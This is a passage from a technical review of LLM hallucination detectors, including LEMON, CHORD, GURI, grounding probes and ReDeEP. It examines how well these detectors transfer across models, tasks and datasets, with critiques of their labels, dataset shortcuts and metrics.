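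The source of the labels also complicates the results. LEMON beats token probability by an average of 13.7 points on the three models with human labels, but by only 5.4 points on the three labelled by Qwen2.5-32B. The difference is concentrated in question answering, where LEMON averages 83.4% on the human-labelled models and 68.8% on the others. The corresponding averages are 68.6% and 63.5% for summaries, and 66.9% and 65.0% for data-to-text writing.

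One likely cause is that Qwen2.5-32B often flags supported claims. In the audit of its labels, it had flagged at least one span in 28 of the 30 answers to questions, whereas people flagged at least one in about 29% of the question-answering responses they labelled. The two figures cover different models, so some of the gap could be real, but its size suggests that many of Qwen2.5-32B's labels are wrong. Random mistakes in the test labels would lower the measured score of even a perfect detector.

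The mistakes may not be random, though. Whenever Qwen2.5-32B labelled the held-out model's responses, it also labelled those of two of the five training models, so LEMON could learn to predict what this judge tends to flag. That would raise its score without improving its ability to find unfaithful text. The newly labelled models also had a limit of 256 tokens per response, which cut off most of their answers to questions. The results on the three human-labelled models are therefore more trustworthy, and they are also more favourable to LEMON.

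### Training on a single model

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, training on one model and testing on the other five. At least four of the five test models come from a different developer than the training model. LEMON averaged 66.9%, only 2.5 points less than with five training models, and token probability averaged 59.8%. This is perhaps the best evidence in the paper that the signal is shared, because a detector trained on only one model's attention has little chance to learn what models have in common.

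Average scores ranged from 64.3% for training on Llama-2-7B to 69.0% for training on Qwen2.5-3B. Each average excludes the training model from the test set, so the difference doesn't show that Qwen2.5-3B is the better model to train on. Training on a Llama model removes one of the easiest targets, while training on a Qwen model removes one of the harder ones. The result also depends on the version of LEMON. The version in which heads exchange information scored 57.6% after training on Llama-2-7B, below the 60.2% for token probability on the same targets.

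### Stopping a response early

LEMON scores each window using only the text up to that point, so it can run while a model is still generating text. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used it to cut off responses when the score suggested an error was coming. In their main example, Llama-2-13B was the held-out model and the task was question answering. When the thresholds let through 90% of the text, the rate of unfaithful content fell by more than 43%, and 73% of responses still reached the user in full.

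The example is favourable. Over all 18 combinations of model and task, a summary measure of the remaining errors fell from 12.3 with token probability to 8.9 with LEMON. On Mistral-Nemo's summaries it fell only from 6.4 to 6.1. These figures also come from trying every threshold on the test data, whereas a developer with a new model would have to choose a threshold before knowing how it would perform.

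### CHORD and the relations between hidden states

CHORD applies a related idea to hidden states. Instead of relying on the individual numbers, Deng and colleagues look at how hidden states relate to one another within a response. They started with fixed formulas, before training any special architecture. For two tokens at positions s and t, the relation is

relation(s, t) = e^(−|s − t|/τ) × ‖hₛ − hₜ‖

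where h is a hidden state, the double bars give the distance between two of them, and τ controls how quickly the relation fades as the tokens get further apart. For each selected token, the method averages the other tokens' hidden states, giving more weight to those with a stronger relation. It then averages the results over the tokens. Similar formulas compare whole layers, or *feature blocks*, which are equal slices of the hidden state. The joint version treats every combination of layer, token and block as a separate node.

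Deng and colleagues tested these features on five pairs of models. They trained a small neural network on one model's answers and applied it to the other's. They also measured *neighbour overlap*. For each of 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, they found the ten most similar pairs in each model and calculated the share that appeared in both lists. Random lists would overlap by about 0.2%.

| Features | Neighbour overlap (%) | AUROC after the move (%) |
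|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden states | 3–11 | 47–52 |
| Relations between layers | 10–24 | 56–60 |
| Relations between tokens | 17–30 | 62–67 |
| Relations between feature blocks | 7–21 | 64–67 |
| Joint relations | 15–30 | 69–73 |

Raw hidden states transfer at chance level. The fixed joint relations are clearly useful, but they do worse than *semantic entropy*, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Semantic entropy scored about 75% on the same kind of test and needs no training. The table also shows that similar geometry isn't enough for good transfer, since relations between layers have a higher neighbour overlap than relations between feature blocks but a much lower AUROC.

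Deng and colleagues show that their features transfer better, but the argument from geometry doesn't fully explain why. Rotating a model's hidden states would leave the distances between tokens unchanged, so the weights in the average would stay the same. But the average is taken over hidden states, and their coordinates would rotate. The feature blocks also depend on how a model happens to order its coordinates. If arbitrary coordinates were the whole reason that probes fail, the fixed relations should fail too.

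### CHORD on a new family of models

The full CHORD method spreads each model's hidden state over a common number of coordinates and fills the gaps with zeros. It then learns the relations instead of using fixed formulas. An attention network combines the nodes using their contents and the differences between their layer, token and block numbers, so CHORD keeps some of the position information that LEMON throws away.

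Training uses *meta-learning*. Each step sets aside one of the training models, updates the detector on the others, and favours updates that also improve detection on the model set aside. This is meant to reduce the detector's reliance on features that only one model has.

The main test used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues trained on two families and tested on the third, which makes this a cleaner test of transfer between families than LEMON's. CHORD's average AUROC on the eight models ranged from 78.8 to 83.0%, with a mean of 80.4%. The strongest baseline, InterrogateLLM, checks whether a model can reconstruct the question from its answer, and it averaged 71.5%. Four conventional trained detectors, mostly based on hidden states, averaged between 49.8 and 51.8%, even though those that needed fixed-length inputs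 received the same padded hidden states as CHORD.

Without the attention network that uses the relations, CHORD's mean fell to 70.8%, and without meta-learning it fell to 72.7%. Removing either part leaves CHORD roughly level with InterrogateLLM. But the version without relation-based attention still scores 19 points higher than the best conventional detector, so relations account for only about a third of CHORD's lead over such detectors. The rest must come from other parts of the framework, such as meta-learning and the way it selects and pools tokens and layers.

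Another experiment kept the model fixed and changed the benchmark, training on six sets of tasks and testing on the seventh. The conventional detectors scored between 63.7 and 68.0%, well above their near-chance results on new model families. This supports the view that hidden-state detectors pick up a real signal of errors and lose it mainly when the model changes. However, the two experiments used different training sets, and Deng and colleagues caution that neither tests a new model and a new benchmark together.

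CHORD's results are better evidence about detecting errors in general than about detecting unfaithful text. Its seven benchmarks include trivia, school mathematics, programming and calls to software tools, and most of them supply no document. An answer counts as correct if it agrees with a reference answer or if the model says that it doesn't know. CHORD did best on tool calls (85.6%) and mathematics (83.0%). The closest benchmark to a document-based task is CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, and CHORD scored between 78 and 83% on it with the Llama and Qwen models. Even on CoQA, the labels record whether an answer agrees with the reference, not whether the passage supports it. The difference between CHORD's 80% and LEMON's 69% also doesn't show that CHORD is better, because CHORD gives one score to a whole answer, while LEMON has to find the unfaithful windows within it.

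### Using the model's output instead

A model's output is easier to compare across models than its internals. At every step, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and sorting these from highest to lowest gives a list that means the same thing in any model. LOS-Net, a detector from 2026, uses the sorted probabilities and the probability of the token the model chose. It is a useful comparison because it avoids the problem of head order, though it isn't an internal detector.

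*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that sorted probabilities don't show which words a model is choosing between. The choice might be between "big" and "huge", which hardly affects the meaning, or between "big" and "small", which reverses it. LOS-Net receives the same numbers in both cases. The paper's detector, GURI, adds the identity of each candidate token. It splits every candidate into pieces with one shared tokenizer and gives each piece a fixed random vector, so the same word has the same code whichever model produced it.

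One of the three datasets, a version of Natural Questions, supplies a passage with each question. The table shows AUROC in percent on that dataset for GURI when it is trained on one model and applied to another without further training. The last row is for LOS-Net trained on the target model.

| Trained on | Tested on Gemma-4-12B | Tested on Llama-3.2-3B | Tested on Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
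| GURI: Gemma-4-12B | 79.0 | 70.4 | 67.9 |
| GURI: Llama-3.2-3B | 67.4 | 73.3 | 65.6 |
| GURI: Ministral-3-8B | 69.3 | 68.3 | 74.0 |
| LOS-Net: target model | 68.3 | 64.0 | 67.0 |

GURI loses about 7 points on average when it moves to a new model, and in four of the six moves it still beats a LOS-Net trained on the target. LOS-Net transfers badly, scoring between 52% and 58% on the same six moves. For the argument about head order, this means a common order can't be enough by itself, because LOS-Net's inputs are already in the same order in every model. Goldshtein and colleagues ran LOS-Net themselves and restricted it to the ten most probable candidates because commercial services reveal only a few.

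ACT-ViT, a 2025 detector that shares several authors with LEMON, uses the full array of hidden states across layers and tokens. LEMON follows ACT-ViT in how it handles layer numbers. Goldshtein and colleagues also tried a version of GURI inspired by ACT-ViT, which keeps 256 numbers for each candidate token instead of one. This version did not consistently improve results when they trained and tested on the same model.

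GURI's labels are crude. They count a response as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, so an answer from memory can pass even if the passage doesn't support it. The open models also had to keep generating text until they reached 100 tokens, even after finishing their answers, and a match in the extra text counted too.

GURI's scores fell more when it moved between questions with a document and questions without one than when the model changed, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use such a detector on documents. The other two datasets, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, supplied only the question in these tests. With the model held fixed, GURI averaged 73.3% when it moved between those two. It averaged 52.9%, close to chance, when it moved between either of them and the dataset with passages, and LOS-Net did no better. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the missing passage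 may not be the only cause.

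## The case for one fixed model that reads every other model's text

LEMON and CHORD move a detector onto a new model's internals. The alternative is to leave the detector on its original model and have that model read the new model's text. Whether a document supports a claim depends on the document and the claim, not on who wrote the claim. One open model can therefore process both, and a classifier can use that model's internal signals to judge text from any source. This avoids head mapping and the near-chance results of raw hidden-state classifiers moved between models. It also works on text from closed models such as GPT-4.

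The remaining risk is that the detector does worse on an unfamiliar model's writing. In the best test so far on document-based text, leaving a generating model's text out of the training data lowered AUROC by about 2 points. The other document-based studies of fixed reading models either didn't test a new generating model or don't make clear whether they did.

### A linear probe on the reading model

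That test comes from Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*. Their detector scores a whole response as follows:

1. Give the reading model the passages, the question and the finished response as one text. It generates nothing.
2. Take the hidden state of every response token at one middle layer, and average them.
3. Put the numbers in the average on a common scale, and compress them into the 512 combinations that vary most across the training data.
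4. Feed these into a logistic classifier, which gives the probability that the response contains an unsupported span.

The compression matters because a hidden state in these models has 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, enough for the classifier to memorize much of its training set. Without compression or any similar limit, AUROC was 8.7 to 20.2 points higher on the training data than on the test data. With compression, the gap was about 1 point.

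Rathmayr and colleagues trained detectors on 15,090 RAGTruth responses and tested them on 2,700 others, 450 from each of the six generating models. AUROC ranged from 87.9% with Qwen2.5-3B as the reading model to 89.4% with Qwen2.5-14B. It was lowest on summaries (77.0 to 83.8%) and between 85 and 88% on both question answering and data-to-text writing.

All six generating models contributed to the training data in this main test. When Rathmayr and colleagues removed one of them from training, the score fell by about 2 points, and the drop was similar when the test inputs were also new to the detector. However, all except Mistral-7B have closely related models in the set. Removing Llama-2-7B leaves the 13B and 70B versions, and removing GPT-4 leaves GPT-3.5. All six also date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may make different mistakes.

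Pooling the tasks also inflates the scores, because unfaithful responses are more than twice as common in data-to-text writing as in RAGTruth's other two tasks. A detector that used only whether a response was data-to-text would have an AUROC of about 68%. Scores for a single task avoid this problem, but the rate of unfaithful responses also varies greatly between generating models, so a detector could score higher by recognizing which model wrote the text. That advantage would disappear on text from an unfamiliar model.

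A fixed reading model must also use the same prompt template and numerical precision as in training. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally mismatched the precision, AUROC fell by 2 to 16 points.

### Whether the internal signals are doing the work

A developer could instead ask the reading model whether the document supports the response. Rathmayr and colleagues tested this on the same four reading models, using the probability of a "Yes" as the score. AUROC ranged from 41.8 to 72.8%, and the probe scored at least 16.6 points higher on every model. They conclude that the hidden states carry information missing from the model's verdict.

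The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled responses and direct questioning used no training. From labels, a detector can learn the annotators' conventions, such as the rule on empty Yelp fields, and which tasks have the most errors. A better comparison is with LettuceDetect, a text classifier that two of the same researchers had built earlier and trained on the same labels. Its larger version, with 396 million parameters, scored 86.4%, only 1.5 to 3 points below the probes. Most of the probe's advantage over direct questioning therefore seems to come from the labels.

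The hidden states appear to add useful information. Averaging the 14B probe's score with LettuceDetect's raised AUROC to 92.4%, so the two detectors must make partly different mistakes.

### Studies without a clear test of a new writer

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) compares seven reading models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It uses 18 kinds of signal from each, including how much each attention head attends to the source, how widely the head spreads its attention, and how large the hidden states are. Several standard classifiers then combine the signals into one score. AUROC on RAGTruth was between 81.4% and 83.7%.

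This detector combines internal signals with external ones, which include the response's length, its word overlap with the source, and the score from HHEM-2.1, Vectara's separate classifier for unsupported text. Singh and colleagues report that the two kinds of per-head attention signal account for over 88% of the importance in one of their classifiers. But there is one of each for every head, so they also make up between 85 and 96% of the inputs, depending on the model. The importance figure is therefore weak evidence that the detector's performance comes mostly from attention.

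The paper reports similar scores for each of the six models in RAGTruth, but these scores give little support to its claim that the results don't depend on the generating model. According to its limitations section, the processed data no longer recorded which model wrote each response. The six groups are therefore artificial sets of 377 responses, and arbitrary groups would be expected to have similar scores. The data was also split at random into training and test sets, so all six models almost certainly contributed to both. The paper mentions no step to keep different models' responses to the same document in the same set, so the test documents may also have appeared in training.

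Singh and colleagues also tested their detectors on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking datasets held out of training. The detectors' balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on supported and unsupported text) was between 67.1 and 69.9%, while MiniCheck, a text-only model that checks claims against documents, reached 75.0%. Singh and colleagues blame the length of the sources. AggreFact's average about 3,000 characters, but they cut the training sources to 1,200. Depending on the reading model, six to nine of the signals pointed the opposite way on the new data.

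The ranking was reversed on RAGTruth, where Rathmayr and colleagues measured MiniCheck at 66.3%, more than 21 points below their probes. The two studies used different internal detectors, but the one that won had been trained on the dataset it was tested on, and the one that lost had not. Using one fixed model to read every text removes the problem of changing models, but a change of dataset can still cause errors.

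Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, used one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to read responses and calculate two measures adapted from ReDeEP. The first compares the meaning of each sentence in a response with the meaning of the part of the document that a given attention head attends to most. The second is how much the feed-forward block in each layer, where models are thought to store much of their factual knowledge, changes the prediction of the next token. The model's 448 heads and 28 layers give 476 numbers per sentence, which a classifier uses to flag unfaithful sentences. If it flags any sentence, the whole response counts as unfaithful.

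The responses answer questions about the financial reports of large US companies. Tan and colleagues report *F1*, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged responses that are unfaithful) with *recall* (the share of unfaithful responses that the detector flags). The detector's F1 was 74.7% on Qwen3-0.6B's own answers and 75.4% on answers by GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5 scored 76.9% as a judge of the GPT-4.1 mini answers, and Qwen3-0.6B scored 44.8% when asked directly.

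This is a promising result for such a small model, but it's hard to say how much of it is transfer. The two scores come from different sets of answers, so their similarity doesn't rule out a loss in performance. It's also unclear from the paper whether GPT-4.1 mini wrote some of the training answers. The test was small. The reported percentages imply that GPT-4.1 mini gave 83 unfaithful answers, and that the detector caught 78 of them and raised 46 false alarms. The labels came from LettuceDetect and two language-model judges, not from people. The detector was also slow. Its two measures took 42 seconds per example on a modest GPU, whereas Rathmayr and colleagues needed 0.06 seconds per response with a 3B reading model on a more powerful one.

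*A Single Direction of Truth* reports the highest scores, but on the least natural text. A Gemma-2 model reads each passage, and the probe uses its hidden state at the final token. For the news datasets, GPT-4.1 mini replaced one sentence of each summary, either with a sentence that kept strictly to the article or with one that added an invented detail. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe's F1 was 99% on CNN/Daily Mail and 97% on XSum. GPT-4.1 mini wrote both the faithful and unfaithful sentences in the training and test data, so these scores don't measure transfer to a new generating model. The paper also warns that sentences written on request may contain patterns that real errors lack.

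The paper also introduces ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories whose last sentence may contradict what came before. In one, a bald character goes for a haircut. Claude Opus wrote the openings and o4-mini wrote the endings, again for both training and testing. The detector's F1 fell to 75%, but it still beat simple word overlap (66%) and lookback ratios (48%). The contradictions are harder to spot because they depend on an inference rather than a new name or number.

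A further experiment suggests that the probe partly measures repetition. On a million sequences of ordinary text, its lowest scores (those furthest from "unfaithful") consistently went to passages that repeat themselves. Pushing Gemma-2-2B's hidden states toward the low-scoring end while it wrote summaries made it repeat itself in 84% of them. Repeating the source is usually faithful, so repetition is a useful cue, but a detector that relies on it could mistake an accurate paraphrase for an unsupported claim.

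### How large the reading model needs to be

With a small reading model, this approach would take little compute, and on RAGTruth the model's size makes little difference to AUROC, which the table gives in percent. The two columns use different signals and different test responses, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reading model | Singh and colleagues | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
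| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 82.5 | – |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81.9 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 81.4 | – |
| Llama-3-3B | 82.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5 | 88.4 |
| Llama-3-8B (left), Llama-3.1-8B (right) | 81.9 | 88.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | 89.4 |

Making the model eighteen times larger raises the score in the first column by at most 2.3 points, and the 3B Llama model does slightly better than the 8B one. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that the difficulty of the task and the quality of the signals limit the scores. It could also mean that the detectors rely on cues that any model can detect, such as which task a response belongs to. If so, a larger model's better reading would barely raise the score.

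Model size mattered more on ContraTales, where F1 rose to 84% with Gemma-2-27B. This fits the idea that a small model can detect that a number is missing from a document, while a larger one helps when finding a contradiction takes some reasoning.

### Evidence from closed-book errors

The most thorough tests on text from unfamiliar models involve no source document. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for invented names, dates and citations in long factual answers. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web and labelled each name, date and citation as supported or not. The researchers then trained one detector on each of five models (two Llama models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B), using only that model's answers, and had each detector read the other models' answers.

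On text from other models, a detector's AUROC was usually within 2 to 4 points of its AUROC on text from its own model. Changing which model wrote the training text also made little difference. A detector on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own, with differences of no more than 2 points. These results are encouraging because each detector was trained on text from only one model.

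However, Obeso and colleagues trained *low-rank adapters*, small additions to the reading model's weights, along with the probe to adapt the model to the detection task. Their cross-model results therefore don't show that a linear probe on an unchanged model would transfer as well. They also note that they weren't targeting text that contradicts a supplied document.

Larger reading models scored higher on every model's answers, though their larger adapters may account for part of this. All the detectors did worse on answers by larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state correct facts that a smaller reading model doesn't know and so can't confirm.

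Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found a similar pattern on TriviaQA. Their detector inserts a few trainable vectors into the reading model's input and applies a linear probe to one of the resulting hidden states. They trained a separate detector on the answers of each of three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and tested it on the answers of the other two. A second comparison added Gemma 3 12B, from a different model family.

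Each detector generally did somewhat better on its own model's answers than on other models' answers. But the detector built on Qwen3-32B was usually the best, even on answers another model had written. Detectors built on small models did worse on answers by stronger models. Mrykhin and Malykh conclude that the size of the reading model matters more than whether it wrote the answer.

This conclusion should not be applied directly to unfaithful text. To recognize a wrong trivia answer, the reading model must have stored some information about the right one, and larger models store more. When the task is to check text against a source document, the document contains the relevant facts, which may be why model size made so little difference on RAGTruth.

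### What the generating model knew

A fixed reading model has no access to the generating model's knowledge or to what that model attended to while writing. This could matter, because *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) examines closed-book errors that models make despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but answered the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and accurate.

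Different models made different errors of this kind. Simhi and colleagues took questions that two models could both answer correctly and compared which ones each got wrong under the altered prompt. The overlap (shared errors divided by errors that either model made) was only 0.09 to 0.16. They add in a footnote, without giving figures, that a probe trained on data not specific to a model was worse at detecting that model's errors than one trained on data built around what the model can answer correctly.

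This finding concerns the training data and doesn't show that a detector has to read the generating model's internals. It also seems to conflict with the Mistral result from Obeso and colleagues, where another model's answers were almost as good for training, possibly because the two studies look for different things. Nobody could tell from the words "Arctic fox" alone whether Llama-3.1-8B knew about the polar bear, but any model that knows the relevant fact about Greenland can tell that the answer is wrong.

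Faithfulness doesn't depend on the generating model's knowledge either. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both wrote that the restaurant in Santa Barbara keeps the same hours all week, and the business record contradicted both. The record also contains the evidence that a reading model would otherwise need to have memorized. The finding from Simhi and colleagues is therefore only weak evidence against using a fixed reading model on document-based text.

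The generating model's internals could still be a useful clue, since no reading model perfectly judges whether a document supports a text. The generating model's attention may reveal that it neglected the document even when the text looks plausible. But its internals can also mislead, for example when the model ignores the document and answers from memory, and the answer happens to match the document. The text is then faithful, yet a detector that looks for neglect of the document would tend to flag it. A detector on a reading model would not, provided that it relies on comparing the answer with the document and not on the answer alone.

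## The case that detectors learn the cues of one task or dataset

Singh and colleagues' detectors use one model to read all text, which avoids having to match different models' internals, but they still did worse than a text-only checker when the dataset changed. This may be because detectors learn shortcuts. If most unfaithful responses in the training data answer one kind of prompt, a classifier can score well by recognizing that kind of prompt. Its score then falls on any dataset where those prompts are no longer linked to unfaithful responses, whichever model reads the text.

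There is good evidence that detectors learn the cues of one task or dataset. The evidence that they learn nothing else is much weaker, partly because in some of the tests a badly placed alarm threshold would produce the same result as a lost signal.

### Probes on three document-based tasks

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues found this problem early in probes for document-based text, in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023). Llama-2-13B summarized news articles, continued conversations using a supplied fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked unfaithful text in each response, and a token counted as unfaithful if at least two had marked it. The probe averages the response's hidden states at each layer, using learned weights, and then combines the layers' predictions.

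When the researchers trained and tested the probe on the same task, its F1 was 75% on summaries, 94% on conversations and 90% on restaurant descriptions. An expert annotator who judged the same responses scored 55%, 89% and 79%. The next table shows how probes scored on new tasks. Each probe in the table had the same amount of training data, less than in the main test, so the own-task scores are a little lower.

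| Test task | Random flagging | Trained on own task | Trained on one other task | Trained on both other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 43 | 70 | 67 (conversations), 65 (restaurants) | 68 |
| Conversations | 79 | 93 | 84 (summaries), 81 (restaurants) | 84 |
| Restaurants | 71 | 86 | 6 (summaries), 71 (conversations) | 71 |

F1 needs a baseline because it depends on how common unfaithful responses are. If a share p of the responses is unfaithful, flagging every response gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). For the restaurant descriptions, p is 54%, which gives an F1 of 70%. The random-flagging column is close to the formula's value for every task.

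The probes trained on other tasks kept most of the gain over random flagging on summaries, about a third of it or less on conversations, and none on restaurant descriptions. The score of 6%, from a probe trained on summaries and tested on restaurant descriptions, mainly shows that the probe flagged almost nothing. The rate of unfaithful responses was 28% in its training summaries and 54% in the restaurant descriptions. A probe with its threshold in the wrong place could score 6% even if it ranked most unfaithful descriptions above faithful ones, because F1 doesn't measure ranking.

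CH-Wang and colleagues left two explanations open. The probes might have overfitted to features specific to each task, in which case training on many tasks could reveal a common signal. Or there might be no common signal.

Another of their experiments kept the task fixed and changed where the errors came from. For summarization, they used an existing set of reference summaries that people had edited to add errors. A probe trained on Llama-2-13B's own summaries had an F1 of 17% on the edited ones, where flagging everything would have given 67%. In the restaurant task, they altered the supplied attributes so that a reference description no longer matched them. A probe trained on these examples scored 71% on the model's natural errors, the same as random flagging. Differences in labelling rules may explain part of the failure on summaries, but a probe can evidently fail on the task it was trained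 on when the text and its errors come from a different source.

By contrast, changing the model that reads the text made no significant difference once the researchers trained new probes. Probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B detected the 13B model's errors about equally well. Models of all three sizes contain the information needed to detect the errors, so the difficulty lies in what a probe learns from one task.

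### The task cue in RAGTruth

Dubanowska and colleagues found that a shortcut in RAGTruth accounts for much of the performance of several well-known detectors. They wrote a rule that ignores what a response says and flags it if the task is data-to-text writing. The table compares this rule with four detectors on Llama-2 responses from all three tasks. SAPLMA feeds hidden states from one layer to a small neural network. SEP is a linear probe that estimates semantic entropy from hidden states. ReDeEP has two versions, one that scores tokens and one that scores larger chunks.

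| Method | Llama-2-7B AUROC | Llama-2-13B AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Flag all data-to-text responses | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| SAPLMA | 70.4 | 80.3 |
| SEP | 71.4 | 80.9 |
| ReDeEP, tokens | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| ReDeEP, chunks | 74.6 | 82.4 |

The rule's score follows from the make-up of the test set. For Llama-2-7B, the reported results imply that 123 of 150 data-to-text responses are unfaithful, along with 52 of 150 answers and 51 of 150 summaries. The rule therefore catches 123 of 226 unfaithful responses (54.4%) and wrongly flags 27 of 224 faithful ones (12.1%). For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of the detection rate and the share of faithful responses left alone:

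(54.4% + 87.9%) / 2 ≈ 71.2%

A detector can exploit this difference between tasks just by recognizing the prompt's format. The data-to-text prompts contain a business record in JSON, a structured data format, and a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer identified these prompts perfectly. A classifier trained on all three tasks can therefore learn to raise its score whenever the prompt contains JSON.

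ReDeEP's results on the separate tasks suggest that it benefits from the same cue. On Llama-2-7B, its token version scored 63.6% on question answering, 57.7% on summaries and 39.5% on data-to-text writing, but 73.3% when the tasks were pooled. On Llama-3-8B, it scored between 51% and 60% on each task and 75.3% when they were pooled.

ReDeEP also requires choosing which copying heads to count, which layers to include when measuring the effect of stored knowledge, and how to weight the two measures. The best settings vary by dataset as well as by model. With settings from RAGTruth, ReDeEP fell to chance on Dolly. With settings from Dolly, its score on RAGTruth fell only from 75.4 to 72.3%, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the data-to-text rule alone scores between 71 and 73% on that model's responses.

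Similar shortcuts occur outside RAGTruth. Dubanowska and colleagues cite an earlier example from Levinstein and Herrmann's work on SAPLMA, which its developers had presented as a detector of true and false statements. Adding negations to the test sentences reduced its accuracy to chance, so it had apparently learned something closer to "true and not negated".

### Moving between RAGTruth's tasks and to SQuAD

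Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on one task or dataset and tested them on another. They compared SAPLMA and ReDeEP with two standard classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, which used hidden states from a single layer. A fifth detector used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a long list of feature values, most of them zero.

The table gives AUROC in percent for Llama-2-7B. The RAGTruth columns are averages over the three tasks and over the six ways to train on one task and test on another. For SQuAD, the transferred detectors were trained on all of RAGTruth.

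| Detector | RAGTruth: own task | RAGTruth: another task | SQuAD: trained on it | SQuAD: moved from RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 57.6 | 51.5 | 68.6 | 51.4 |
| Random forest | 53.5 | 50.9 | 65.8 | 50.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 59.0 | 50.1 | 66.8 | 48.5 |
| SAPLMA | 56.1 | 55.2 | – | 55.2 |
| ReDeEP | – | – | 51.6 | 51.6 |

Detectors trained on SQuAD did no better when tested on RAGTruth. Logistic regression scored 44.8% on the pooled RAGTruth responses, compared with 79.5% when it was trained on them. The results for Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Phi-3.5-mini were also mostly close to 50%. The paper concludes that no tested method did better than random outside its training data.

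The transfer tests between RAGTruth's tasks only weakly support that conclusion, because most of the detectors barely worked on their own task. SAPLMA lost only a point on average, but it started only 6 points above chance. Each task has 150 test responses, so a detector with no signal would often score about 5 points above or below 50%. The detectors also used the layers and settings that did best on the pooled data, where recognizing JSON helps, and these may not have been the best for finding errors within a task.

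A more serious problem is that some of these AUROC figures seem to have been calculated from yes-or-no decisions instead of the detectors' scores. In the Llama-2-7B transfer tests, the AUROC figures for logistic regression and the random forest match the reported recall to within about a point in all but two of 34 cases, as expected if AUROC was calculated this way and recall was averaged over the two classes. The sparse-autoencoder detector flagged every response in five of its six moves between tasks and scored exactly 50% each time. AUROC calculated from yes-or-no decisions doesn't measure ranking alone. If a detector's scores all rise above its threshold after a move, it will flag everything and get 50%, even if it still ranks unfaithful responses above faithful ones.

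SAPLMA's figures evidently do come from its scores, since its AUROC was 59.3% when it was trained on question answering and tested on data-to-text writing, even though it also flagged every response there. When it was trained on summaries instead, its AUROC on data-to-text writing was 65.3%. On Llama-3-8B, random forests trained on the other two tasks reached 63.4% and 61.5% on question answering. So "no better than random" is slightly too strong, and the weakest results may be partly due to the threshold.

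The tests of transfer to SQuAD are more informative, because the simple classifiers reached 66 to 69% when trained on SQuAD but lost nearly all of their advantage over chance when trained elsewhere and tested on it. But the labels also changed, since for SQuAD Llama-3-70B judged whether a model's answer agreed with a reference answer. ReDeEP did no better on SQuAD with settings tuned there than with settings from RAGTruth, so its poor result is not evidence about transfer.

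Matys and colleagues also found evidence against the claim that detectors generally fail to transfer. Their hidden-state detector for Llama-3.1-8B worked well on questions after training only on summaries. The same kind of detector for Gemma-2-9B scored far below chance on one dataset, so how well detectors transfer seems to vary a great deal by model.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers in six domains

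Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) argue in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* that the internal signs of error differ between kinds of knowledge. Their evidence comes mainly from closed-book tests, and their labels record whether an answer is wrong, not whether a document supports it.

They looked at individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the hidden state by multiplying its activation by the size of its output weights, which gives between about 320,000 and 920,000 numbers per question. A logistic classifier with a penalty that sets most weights to zero then picks out a small set of predictive neurons.

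On average, the classifiers scored 78.3% on new questions from their own domain and 56.3% on other domains. The drop ranged from 16 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 29 for Phi-3.5-mini. Scores for detecting software vulnerabilities were unusually low, at 58.5% within the domain. Leaving out that domain raises the averages to about 82% and 59%, which widens the gap slightly.

The domains, however, differ in format as well as subject. The general knowledge questions require a short free-text answer, the finance task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and the moral and software questions require a choice between two options. The best transfer was between law and science, at 69.8% in one direction and 72.2% in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both fields rely on structured reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that both datasets are multiple choice.

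Format could also explain why some classifiers did much worse than chance. On one model, a classifier trained on software questions scored 21.0% on moral ones. Suppose, for example, the model answers "yes" too often on software questions and "no" too often on moral ones. Neurons that are active before a "yes" would then predict errors on software questions but correct answers on moral ones. The classifier would rank the moral answers in reverse without having learned anything about software or morals.

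The results also don't establish that each domain has its own population of error neurons. When the researchers retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, the two sets of selected neurons had an average overlap of 0.47 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set), so different selections don't imply different mechanisms. Switching off the selected neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by only about 0.2 percentage points, so they seem to correlate with errors rather than cause them. The test sets were small, with 26 to 264 questions.

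### Changing the language or the questions

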